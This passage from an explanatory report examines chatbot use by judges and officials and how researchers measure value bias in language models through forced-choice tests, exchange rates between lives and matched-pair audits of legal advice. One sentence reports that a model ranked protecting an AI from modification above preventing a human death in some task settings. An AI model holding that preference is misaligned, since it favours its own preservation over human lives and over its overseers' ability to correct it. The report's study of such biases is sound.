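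Davis (2026), in *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*, reports that Rosenstengel imposed no sanction but barred the use of AI in presenting arguments in her court. The lawyer told Reuters that he had used AI responsibly. Rosenstengel's order of 30 November also has a footnote addressed to any AI agent that reads it. The law professor Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Judge's Opinion Gives Instructions to "Any AI Agent Reading This Order"* (2026), doubts that such a footnote will affect any program's behaviour.

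The hearing is a clear case of a model's output determining which arguments reach a judge. We don't know whether that output favoured or disfavoured the claimant, and it would be hard to find out without seeing what the lawyer typed. Rosenstengel noticed because the lawyer had to type in front of her. If he had put the same questions to the chatbot the night before and memorised the answers, she would have heard a fluent argument and had no reason to ask where it came from.

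### Officials: licences, messages and decisions

Governments publish more about their language models than law firms do, but most of it describes the tools themselves. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* collects much of what is public on the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. AlgorithmWatch, a campaigning research organisation with offices in the last two, focused on chatbots that do research, summarise documents or suggest ideas for officials. Many other entries in government registers, such as systems that answer the public's questions or detect plastic in water, have no bearing on value bias.

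The British government built its own assistant, Redbox, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In the summer of 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent about 30,000 messages a week. By October the government was winding it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot Chat for free. The Ministry of Justice agreed with OpenAI to give 2,500 civil servants ChatGPT Enterprise, and the Cabinet Office has been moving to Google's Gemini.

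The Redbox figures come closest to measuring activity, and they average about five messages per user per week. That average could come from 6,000 officials who each ask something every working day, or from a few hundred heavy users and many who tried it once. Messages also do not correspond to decisions. One official might send ten messages to shorten a letter, while another might send a single message asking which of two applicants better meets the criteria for a grant.

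The number of licences is less direct evidence of influence on decisions than the number of messages. The Ministry of Justice's 2,500 licences limit how many of its staff can use that product, but some holders may never open it. Estimating how many decisions the tool informs would require knowing how many holders use it, what share of their requests ask for an assessment, and how many of those requests concern a decision that the official goes on to take. Only the first is the sort of number a supplier's dashboard shows. Officials without a licence can also use a chatbot on a personal phone, so more than 2,500 of the ministry's staff may use chatbots.

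Switching suppliers can also make an audit out of date. An official who moved from Redbox to Copilot in 2025 may have changed models without changing how they worked, and an audit of Redbox would show little about the advice they receive now.

Germany has a public register of federal AI systems, and some states run their own assistants, such as F13 in Baden-Württemberg and LLMoin in Hamburg. When members of the left-wing party Die Linke asked in a parliamentary question about the federal government's use of AI, the government's October 2025 reply largely referred them to material it had already published. Switzerland also keeps a database of AI projects. Swiss newspapers have written repeatedly about GovGPT, an assistant built on Meta's Llama model, but official government websites have not mentioned it, so a search limited to official registers would have missed it.

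In the United States, federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Like the Brazilian judiciary's list of projects, these inventories count tools rather than the people who use them. A staff survey would give a better measure of actual use, but officials might forget or not report some of it, for the same reasons as judges. Inventories also can't show whether AI was used in a decision made outside any listed system. For example, the suspicion that a chatbot supplied the formula for the American tariffs of April 2025 is based on the formula's resemblance to chatbots' answers, not on any record of use.

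### Ministers' prompts

A prompt, the text that a person types into a model, shows most of what a licence count leaves out, such as whether an official wanted a definition or a recommendation, and whether the request named a person, a group or a party. Testers can also resubmit a prompt with one detail changed and compare the replies, which is how a matched-pair audit works. Without real prompts, they have to guess what officials type. AlgorithmWatch wrote prompts like those it expected from officials and found that small changes sometimes altered a model's assessment of the evidence, so a wrong guess about wording could produce a wrong finding about bias.

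The most successful disclosure so far concerns Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. The magazine New Scientist used a freedom-of-information request, a legal demand for a public body's records, to obtain what Kyle had asked ChatGPT. The government released seven questions, including which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" means, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI.

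The podcast question was about Kyle's own publicity, and anyone can check a definition against other sources. The question about businesses required far more judgment from the model. Its answer could have cited regulation, poor skills, high costs or sensible caution as the cause, and each points to a different policy. A political lean in the model might have affected that choice. A bias between ethnic groups or nationalities was unlikely to affect the answer, since the question mentioned none. Seven questions are too few to show how ministers generally use chatbots, and we can't tell from them whether Kyle gave any weight to the replies.

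The government rejected later requests for longer lists of prompts as "vexatious", a ground on which British public bodies can refuse requests they consider an unreasonable burden. AlgorithmWatch looked for similar successful requests in Germany and Switzerland, including in public collections of earlier requests, and found none.

It then made its own request for the prompts that the German chancellor, digital minister and research minister had written in their official capacities. The Digital Ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not so far used AI chatbots in that role. But Wildberger had told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often used them, Claude in particular, for one to two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He said he gave the chatbot unordered ideas, asked it to organise them and add two or three more, thought about the result and then went back to it, usually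 four or five times.

Both statements could be literally true if the ministry counts only the use of official accounts, or treats a minister's preparatory thinking as private. AlgorithmWatch doubts that such use could fall outside the minister's function. For the purpose of tracing influence, it is surely right, because a minister's ideas about digital policy affect the ministry even if they were developed on a personal account. The Research Ministry gave a similar answer about its minister, Dorothee Bär, and the Chancellery's reply was overdue when AlgorithmWatch published its article.

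Wildberger describes a use that falls between the categories of delegation. He supplies the first ideas and reviews every draft, which should limit the model's influence. But the model's output determines which idea comes first and adds others, and a minister can't weigh an option that isn't on the list. Using the model for an hour or two a day would leave a long record of these choices, and without that record outsiders can't tell whether he uses it for legislation or speeches.

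Other leaders have mentioned using AI without giving details. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said in a speech that he had tried out an AI tool on the government's "active pension" bill and that what it offered, even down to specific wording, was astonishing. He did not name the tool, so anyone who wanted to test it for bias would not know which model to test.

Court cases sometimes reveal prompts that a disclosure request would probably never uncover. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting, describes a case of grievous bodily harm in which a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with the mother to Copilot. The officer told it to write a victim's statement that would "achieve the highest sentence" and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal refused the offender's application to challenge a four-year sentence, but said no police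 officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way.

The prompt shows that the officer asked for a slant towards a harsh sentence. Without the prompt, the finished statement might have looked like evidence that Copilot is biased towards harsh sentences. A *value bias* would be any slant that remained after a neutral request, so the prompt is needed to distinguish it from a slant the user asked for.

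Even a complete list of prompts would leave gaps. Organisations add hidden instructions to the tools they install, officials attach documents, and suppliers replace models every few months, so a prompt from 2025 may get a different answer today. A useful disclosure would include the date, the model's name and version, any attached files, the reply, and the memo or decision the official then wrote. The memo or decision matters most, because it would show whether the official followed the reply. But each additional item gives a public body more to search for and more grounds to refuse. The release of Kyle's seven questions suggests that a narrow request, for one named person and one tool, is more likely to succeed than a broad one, although a single success is weak evidence.

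## Measuring a model's value bias with forced choices

The best-known test of whether a model's values are biased is the forced-choice test that Mazeika and colleagues published in February 2025. It produced the estimate that GPT-4o values one Nigerian life as much as twenty American lives. The researchers calculated this ratio, which GPT-4o never stated itself, from thousands of one-letter replies using two rounds of curve-fitting, and some of the steps have a large effect on its size.

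### From one-letter replies to an exchange rate

The tester starts with a list of outcomes, each described in a short sentence. To compare how a model values lives in different countries, the tester varies the nationality and number of people in the sentences. One might describe saving 10 Japanese people from a terminal illness, and another saving 500 Americans. In the prompt, the tester presents two outcomes as options A and B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the model to reply with one letter only.

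A model's replies vary at random, so Mazeika and colleagues usually asked each question ten times. They also asked it with the options swapped, because models often favour one letter regardless of which option it labels. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked A in both orders. When the amount was $10,000 it picked the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000 it picked the car. They concluded that always picking A indicates indifference, which averaging over the two orders turns into an even split. In support, they showed that for a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged choices predicted other choices much better than utilities fitted without averaging.

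The next step turns choices into numbers. A Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives every outcome a *utility*, a number for how strongly the language model favours it. The utility of outcome x varies at random around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

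where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It equals 0.5 when the two averages are the same and approaches 1 as x pulls ahead. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best reproduce all the observed choices at once.

The last step relates utility to quantity. For each group X, the tester fits a curve to the utilities of saving different numbers of its members:

U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

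Here b_X is the utility of saving one person, since ln 1 = 0, and the slope a_X measures how much utility rises as more people are saved. Mazeika and colleagues left out any group whose utilities fitted such a curve badly. The exchange rate is the number of people from one group who must be saved to match the utility of saving one person from another.

Take two invented countries, Arden and Brell, and a question about saving ten people from each. The model picks Arden 9 times out of 10 when Arden is option A and 5 times out of 10 when it is option B, which makes 14 out of 20, or 70 per cent. If each utility has a variance of 0.5, the bottom of the fraction is 1. Since Φ(0.52) is about 0.70, saving ten people from Arden has a utility 0.52 higher than saving ten from Brell. Now suppose that both curves have a slope of 0.5. The number of people from Brell who match ten from Arden must satisfy

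0.5 ln N = 0.5 ln 10 + 0.52

so N = 10 × e^1.04, or about 28. The exchange rate is 2.8 to 1.

If the slope were 0.25, the same 70 per cent would give a rate of e^(0.52/0.25), or 8 to 1. The rate depends on how much the group affects the model's choices relative to how much the number of people affects them. A model that barely distinguishes ten lives from a hundred will therefore have a high exchange rate even if it leans only mildly towards one group. A rate of 20 to 1 could come from a model that picks Arden 93 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal (with a slope of 0.5) or 77 per cent of the time (with a slope of 0.25). Anyone who publishes a rate should also publish the percentage for equal numbers, which is much easier to interpret.

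### Results from GPT-4o to the models of 2026

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. They note that the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked outright. The 20 to 1 figure comes from a reading of their chart of countries, which Arctotherium made famous, and does not appear in their text. The chart has Nigeria at the top, followed by Pakistan, India, Brazil, China and Japan, then four European countries and finally the United States.

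Arctotherium's October 2025 repetition found rates of similar size by race. GPT-5's choices implied that a white life was worth about a twentieth of a non-white one, with almost no difference among the non-white groups. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices, a white life was worth an eighth of a Black one and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, gave results much like GPT-5's. Differences by sex were smaller. A man's life was worth about two-thirds of a woman's in Claude Haiku 4.5's choices, and a woman's life was worth 4.35 times a man's in GPT-5 Mini's. Only Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, treated the groups roughly equally.

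On immigration status, the models differed even in which group they favored. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated one undocumented immigrant as worth more than 40 native-born Americans, while DeepSeek V3.1 treated one native-born American as worth more than four skilled immigrants. Haiku ranked "undocumented immigrants" first and "illegal aliens", a separate category, second from last, above only the officers who enforce immigration law. The two labels describe largely the same people, so Haiku's replies must have depended heavily on the associations of the words, perhaps because people who write "illegal alien" tend to express different attitudes from people who write "undocumented immigrant". American immigration statutes use the word "alien", so a rate measured with "undocumented immigrant" would be a poor guide to how the model handles a file in the statute's language.

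*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) is the best test of later models. Zhou and Ackerman applied the same method to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1, but left out the strongest models of the time because of the cost. They fitted separate rankings for countries, religions, animals and political policies, and held back 5 per cent of the pairs to test the fit. The models' choices were highly consistent, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the held-back choices on average and never less than 88.9 per cent. When two outcomes differed only in the number of people saved, the models almost always ranked saving more people higher.

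The preference for people in poorer countries persists in all seven models, whose three highest-ranked country outcomes involved saving people from places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Bangladesh or Yemen. Americans ranked low less consistently. The United States was among the bottom three only for MiMo V2.5 Pro, while Russia and Saudi Arabia were each among the bottom three for five models. Zhou and Ackerman published country rankings but no exchange rates, so we can't tell whether any of these models still has a gap as wide as 20 to 1.

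The published utilities allow a rough calculation for religion. In DeepSeek V3.2, saving one Christian has a utility of −2.57 and saving one atheist −2.61, while saving 1,000 of each gives 2.49 and 2.21. If the curves between these points are logarithmic, one Christian is worth about 1.06 atheists, and 1,000 Christians are worth about 1,500 atheists. In GLM-5.1, one atheist is worth about 1.1 Christians. In GPT-4o, one atheist was worth ten Christians, so the gap has nearly closed in GLM-5.1 and reversed in DeepSeek V3.2. Six of the seven models still ranked "one Christian saved" among their bottom three religious outcomes, but the differences in utility behind such a ranking can be small.

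The policy rankings may matter more to a court than the rankings of lives, because a judge's question about sentencing is closer to criminal justice policy than to a choice between dying strangers. Six of the seven models ranked a wider death penalty and harsher punishments among their three least preferred policies. Four ranked abolishing mandatory minimum sentences for non-violent offences, together with decriminalising marijuana, among their top three.

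Zhou and Ackerman did not test race, sex or immigration status, so their results neither confirm nor overturn the October 2025 rates for those attributes.

### How the models may understand the question

Soon after the original paper came out, critics argued that its prompt left the consequences of each choice unclear. The prompt describes two events and asks which state of the world the model prefers, but it doesn't say that choosing A means that the people in B will die. A model could therefore treat the options as two pieces of news and pick the more welcome one. For example, someone could prefer the news that a patient in Nigeria has survived malaria to the same news about a patient in Ohio without valuing the American's life less, because a case in Ohio raises the question of how malaria got there.

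One critic tested this with the paper's own code, adding to each option the deaths it would entail. The groups stayed in the same order, but most of the gap between them disappeared. On GPT-4o, the exchange rate fell from 6.2 American lives per Japanese life with the original wording to 1.7 with the explicit wording. The same results imply that the rate between Nigerians and Americans fell from about 12:1 to about 2:1. The rate between Christians and atheists fell from 5.9 to 1.4.

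The paper's lead author replied that the team had meant the model to compare states of the world against an assumed baseline, and that stating the deaths changes the states being compared, so the utilities should differ somewhat. Terminal illness, unlike malaria, exists everywhere, so a case in America is no surprise. The team had tried adding "who would otherwise die", partly to rule out differences in health care between countries, and the rates had barely changed.

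The reply about terminal illness addresses the malaria example but doesn't explain the new numbers. If GPT-4o already understood that choosing one group meant losing the other, spelling this out should have changed little. The lead author also accepted that models do not have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. This matters for anyone who uses a model at work, because a request for a legal assessment usually calls for several paragraphs of reasoning rather than a single letter.

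Mazeika and colleagues had checked the effect of wording themselves. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed the question after long stretches of software code. GPT-4o's utilities remained highly correlated across these variations. But when a correlation covers many unlike outcomes, it depends mostly on the large differences, such as that between saving a child and saving a computer file, and can stay high even if the gap between two nationalities shrinks. The checks therefore give much weaker support to any particular exchange rate than to the claim that the broad ranking is stable.

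Another objection is that a forced answer may not show how someone would act. A person made to choose between saving ten Germans and saving eight Brazilians might reject the question, tick a box because the form required it, and behave quite differently if lives were at stake. The lead author replied that economists routinely use forced choices and that averaging over both orders of the options captures indifference. It does, but the method cannot distinguish indifference from rejection of the question. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, counted any reply other than a clear choice as half a vote for each option, so a model that refused on principle would look the same as one with no preference.

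On the other hand, if the models chose answers arbitrarily, their utilities would not predict new choices 94 per cent of the time, so the replies follow some stable rule. The models might value lives unequally, or they might follow a rule for answering questionnaires, such as "favour the group that is usually worse off". Both would produce the same answers, and asking more questions of the same kind would not show which explanation is right. Some critics therefore objected to the paper's phrase "willing to trade off", because it suggests that GPT-4o would sacrifice Americans if it were planning a military operation or allocating a charity's budget, and nobody had tested it in either situation.

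### The same choice inside a different task

People rarely ask models bare forced-choice questions. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the *deployment context*, the task in which a question reaches the model, changes the answers. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Small 4, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Llama) faced the same choices in five settings: as a bare question, and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models could reason for up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) before choosing A or B. The researchers collected more than 1.2 million choices and found the same general patterns when they repeated the tests with one-letter replies.

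In half of the study, models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes", which is more democratic and where people live longer. On Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly changed the choices in 22 of 60 comparisons (37 per cent). The changes that earlier robustness checks had tested had much smaller effects. Paraphrasing the instructions significantly changed the choices in 3 of 30 comparisons (10 per cent), and changing the setting that controls randomness did so in 8 of 150 (5 per cent). Compared with their own averages, all five models leaned towards richer countries when given only the bare question and towards poorer ones when writing the video script.

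The other half followed Mazeika's design with 50 outcomes, including averted deaths in seven world regions, sums of money, rescued animals and global disasters. The broad order was similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of tasks, where 1 would mean an identical order. But 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Outcomes about human life, animals and the model's own survival moved most, and global disasters moved least. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked protecting an AI from modification above preventing one death for six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay, for two regions when it was the video script, and for none in the other three tasks.

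Trhlik and colleagues also report that the exchange rate between two outcomes shifted by a median of 2.47-fold across the five settings. They calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's, and each shift by dividing the largest of the five rates by the smallest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest median shift, 3.68-fold. Because this measure compares the two most extreme settings, it exaggerates the change a user would see when moving between two ordinary tasks, which was typically 1.55-fold.

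Trhlik and colleagues' rate is a ratio of *utilities*, with "no change" fixed at zero, while Mazeika's is a ratio of *numbers of people*, which depends exponentially on the gap between two utilities. The 2.47 therefore can't be applied to Mazeika's 20 to 1 to give a range of 8 to 1 to 49 to 1. If a new task halved the gap between Nigerians and Americans and left the slopes unchanged, 20 to 1 would become the square root of 20, or about 4.5 to 1. If the task doubled the gap, the rate would be 400 to 1. Trhlik and colleagues' study gives strong evidence that rates depend on the task, but not of how much a rate between lives would change in a court.

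A prompt can also shift a model's choices in ways its writer did not intend. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a model chose between people from a wealthier area and people from public housing. It chose the wealthier group 14 per cent of the time, and a survey cue in that group's favour raised this to 48 per cent. The matching cue in favour of the public-housing group instead lowered that group's share from 86 to 67 per cent. Court files are full of such cues, since each side writes its brief to influence the reader.

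Even the direction of a preference between countries can depend on what the tester asks. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, told five models which country a user came from and offered between $1 and $25 for accepting an hour's delay to an appointment. For each of 193 countries, they recorded the amount at which each model switched from "No" to "Yes". That amount averaged $12.20 for users in Europe and $7.50 for users in Africa, and it was highest for Europe in all five models.

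GPT-5.4 mini was tested in both this study and Zhou and Ackerman's. It ranked saving people from Indonesia, Bangladesh and Vietnam at the top, yet it accepted $5.50 for an hour of an Asian user's time and required $8.80 for a European's. These answers need not conflict, because wages differ between countries and the higher price for a European's hour may be a reasonable estimate of lost earnings. In two other models, average income explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in price. But a tester who had seen only the ranking of lives would have predicted the opposite pattern. Wording affected these results too, and after one rephrasing Mistral Large 3 required $25 for users in every country.

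### What an auditor can infer about help with a ruling

Suppose an auditor must advise a court on the model that our invented judge uses for bail decisions, and finds a published rate of 8 to 1 against the defendant's ethnic group. If the testers presented the options in both orders and repeated the questions enough times, the auditor may infer that the group's label affected the model's answers to a bare question about lives. That is a good reason to make ethnicity a priority for testing. If other models from the same period rank the groups similarly, the auditor may also expect a similar ranking in an untested model, though with less confidence.

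The auditor cannot infer from the number 8 that the model gives this defendant's interests an eighth of the weight it gives anyone else's. The number depends on the wording, on whether the model reasons before answering, and on how much weight the model gives to the number of people. A bail decision also doesn't involve trading off different numbers of people. The published direction of the bias doesn't establish which way the model's advice would lean, if it leans at all.

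A rate close to 1 also does not show that a model is unbiased in other settings. Grok 4 Fast treated races and sexes roughly equally when asked the bare question, but Trhlik and colleagues found that answers to the bare question differed from those in most other tasks. The court's product has its own hidden instructions, so its answers may differ again.

An auditor could make the method much more relevant by placing the choice inside the court's own task. The test could ask the installed product, while it drafts a bail order, which of two defendants to release when there is room for only one and they differ only in ethnic group. Trhlik and colleagues list legal texts among the settings they did not test, so published figures from other settings can't replace this test. Six ethnic groups make 15 pairs. Ten repetitions of each pair in each order would need only 300 replies, but a result of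 70 per cent for one pair would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. With 100 repetitions in each order, the margin falls to about six points, and the test needs 3,000 replies, far fewer than the 24,500 that Trhlik and colleagues collected from each model in each setting. The auditor should spread the repetitions over several wordings, because a result from a single wording may not hold for others, and should report the share of choices for each pair without converting it into lives.

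## Testing whether the bias appears in advice on legal and policy cases

Some researchers have tested whether a model's bias reaches its advice by taking its forced-choice ranking and looking for effects in its other work. Others have ignored rankings and compared the model's advice on case files that differ in one respect, which is closer to what a court needs to know.

### Whether a ranking carries over to other tasks

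Zhou and Ackerman fitted their rankings in order to test whether a model does better work for an outcome it ranks highly. They told each of seven models that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of one nationality, if its text won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. The models wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. A panel of three language models then compared the texts from the two versions without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

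In 8,400 comparisons, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. The 95 per cent interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 48.7 to 53.6 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain. The panel could recognise better writing, since text written after a plain request for effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, and text from a model called "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2 per cent of the time.

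This experiment tested motivation, but a bail memo can be biased without it. The essays had nothing to do with the people the sponsor would save, and the panel scored their quality, not which side they favoured. A prejudiced clerk might write equally polished memos about every defendant and still recommend jail more often for defendants from some groups. Zhou and Ackerman warn against treating a ranking as evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Their result supports that warning, but it doesn't show that advice about the ranked groups is free of bias.

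The same study did find one case where the cause affected the work. When winning would fund something harmful, the model's text beat text written with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time, and 29.9 per cent for grant summaries, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. They chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the effect may not come from the rankings. It is still a reason to check whether models write weaker drafts for defendants accused of repugnant crimes.

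Advice about donations gave a very different result. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed models at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They asked each model which recipient it preferred in every pair drawn from 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two recipients to give money to. The ranking implied by this advice matched the model's preferences very closely, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91. All five models also refused more often when the question involved recipients they ranked low.

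Slama and colleagues also tested effort, with results similar to Zhou and Ackerman's. The models answered reading questions, supposedly to win money for a recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. On longer, multi-step tasks, the recipient made no detectable difference.

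The contrast between donations and essays makes sense because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are almost the same question, and neither comes with facts that could settle it. Slama and colleagues also added "I understand that this is a subjective decision" to reduce refusals, and they acknowledge that this may have given the models permission to use their own preferences. A bail file, by contrast, contains facts, and the law determines which of them count. A model's ranking should therefore matter most when an official asks an open question, such as which of two equally qualified applicants deserves a grant, and least when a clear rule determines the answer.

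Preferences may also fail to carry over from one kind of choice to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the answers models gave on standard preference tests with the choices they made in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for the other player's gains and for the environment than the choices did.

### How a matched-pair audit works

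A court can test whether its model's bail advice depends on a defendant's ethnic group by running a *matched-pair audit*, in which the model advises on two versions of a file that differ only in that attribute.

The auditor first chooses the case files. Close cases are the most likely to reveal a bias, but a set of only close cases will overstate how often the bias changes advice in ordinary work. It is best to include clear cases too and report the results for each kind separately.

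The next step is to change one attribute and nothing else. This is hard to do with names, because a surname can suggest a religion or social class as well as an ethnic group. Using several names for each group reduces the risk that one unusual name produces the result. A third version with a neutral label, such as "the defendant", helps to show whether the model favours one group or penalises the other.

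*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) isolated the effect of job titles on a non-legal task, estimating salaries. The researchers gave 11 models 495 pairs of similar jobs, one in artificial intelligence and one not. They tried both titles with both sets of job details, so each comparison changed only the title. If they had compared only the original listings, other differences between the jobs might have explained part of the gap in the estimates. The AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2 per cent, with an interval from 9.0 to 11.4. In the real records, the AI jobs paid only 2.7 per cent more than the jobs they were paired with.

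The auditor must then control for the order of the parties and the answer options. Where a file has two parties, each should come first in half the runs. A bail file has only one defendant, but the instruction to answer "release or jail" should also appear as "jail or release".

As in a forced-choice test, the auditor should submit each version more than once, in a new conversation each time, to measure how often the advice changes by chance. If the advice changes in 14 per cent of files when the auditor resubmits the same version, and in 16 per cent when the auditor changes the name, nearly all of the changes are noise.

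The last step is to calculate the difference and its interval. Take 200 files and, to keep the arithmetic simple, one recommendation for each version. Let *b* be the number of files in which the model recommends jail only under the minority name, *c* the number in which it recommends jail only under the majority name, and *n* the number of files. Then

difference = (b − c) / n

margin = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

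If b is 22 and c is 10, the model recommends jail 6 percentage points more often under the minority name, with a margin of about 5.5 points. The interval runs from 0.5 to 11.5 points, so the audit has found a bias that could be trivial or serious.

Now suppose that b is 17 and c is 15. The difference is one point, and the interval runs from about −4.5 to 6.5. This result is compatible with a bias of six points against the minority, even though an auditor might report it as "no significant difference". If the advice kept changing in 16 per cent of files, the auditor would need about 1,500 files to reduce the margin of error to two points. Running one file a thousand times instead would give a precise answer about that file but little information about the rest.

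### A war-crimes appeal with two versions of the defendant

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a design of this kind on a full legal case. They borrowed it from Spamann and Klöhn, who had given 31 US federal judges an appeal based on a real case at the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he could be convicted only if he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

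The experiment had four versions. In two, the defendant was a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. In the other two, he was a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Within each pair, the judges received a precedent that supported upholding the conviction in one version and reversing it in the other. The precedent was legally relevant, while the defendant's later conduct was meant to be irrelevant, although Posner and Saran note that a judge could arguably treat remorse as evidence of the defendant's original intent.

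Posner and Saran ran each version 25 times on GPT-4o, for 100 decisions in all. The model upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported it and in 38 of 50 when precedent opposed it. The defendant's character made no significant difference. The published estimates imply that GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 45 of 50 runs for the sympathetic defendant and 42 of 50 for the unsympathetic one.

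The human judges did almost the reverse, showing no significant response to precedent but being 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic man. With only 31 judges, the interval for that estimate is wide, from 8 to 61 points. The gap between GPT-4o and the judges was widest when precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic. In those cases GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while the judges upheld it 40 per cent of the time.

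This null result is informative because it can be compared with the effect found in human judges. A rough calculation from the 100 runs gives a margin of error of about 13 points on GPT-4o's difference, small enough to rule out an effect as large as the judges' but not a small one. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so if the model favoured both Serbs and remorseful people, the two biases could have cancelled out.

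The judges' explanations didn't reveal their bias, because they gave standard legal reasons and never mentioned sympathy. GPT-4o didn't mention sympathy either. Its reasons always supported its decision, but three judges ruled against the side their own reasoning supported. The judges had only an hour for the whole case, so that error rate may not apply to ordinary work.

GPT-4o's results changed when Posner and Saran changed its instructions. When they told it to act as a legal scholar and assess whether the trial court was right, sympathy had a significant effect. By their description, the model agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the opposite of the judges' pattern. When they told it to decide as a judge and take sympathy into account, they found no sympathy effect, but the effect of precedent also disappeared. A court that edits its tool's hidden instructions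 may therefore invalidate an earlier audit.

The results for other models are more mixed. Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini followed precedent and showed no sympathy effect. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant at both randomness settings that Posner and Saran tried, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on the sympathetic defendant at one setting and neutral at the other.

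Posner and Saran suggest that some newer models responded to sympathy because they could read the whole file, while GPT-4o worked from summaries that probably left out subtle cues. This explanation is doubtful because they summarised only the trial judgment and the precedent. By their own account, the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. We can conclude only that GPT-4o ignored sympathy in this case when cast as a judge, not that language models in general ignore it.

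They also doubt that ignoring sympathy makes GPT-4o the better judge, because law students in the same experiment made similar decisions. That dispute is about the role of judges. If the concern is that advice will vary with legally irrelevant facts about a person, GPT-4o gave less cause for concern in this experiment than the judges did.

### Consistency in sentencing and sympathy for victims

Models can also be more consistent than judges. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. All the models also came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did, which the researchers treat as a sign of greater accuracy.

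The finding about consistency matters to defendants, because it is unfair for a sentence to depend on which judge hears the case, whatever the reason. The finding about accuracy is weaker, because a model can count as more accurate than the judges while always being harsher than their average. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and they differ from it by 2.4 years on average. A model that gives 9.5 years every time differs from it by only 1.5 years.

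A consistent model can still have a value bias. It could add exactly one year to the sentence of every defendant from a particular group, with no random variation. To detect this, a tester has to change the defendant's group and compare the sentences, because measuring how widely the sentences vary can't reveal it.

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for two human biases. The virtuous victim effect, the tendency to regard people as more moral because somebody has wronged them, was larger in the models than in people. The halo effect, in which one impressive quality makes everything else about a person seem better, was slightly smaller in the models than in people, and much smaller when the prestige came from credentials.

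Whether these models are more or less biased than people depends on the bias. An expert witness's titles might sway a model less than they would sway a judge, while a victim's suffering might make the model too ready to believe the rest of the victim's account. The researchers judged that the models did modestly better than people overall, but that results varied too much between models and between replies for courts to use them yet.

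Rozado's test of 20 models found no significant difference by ethnicity in unfavourable decisions and almost none by sex. It covered more models than any of the studies above, but each decision was based on a much shorter file than the one in the war-crimes appeal.

### Custody after a Czech divorce

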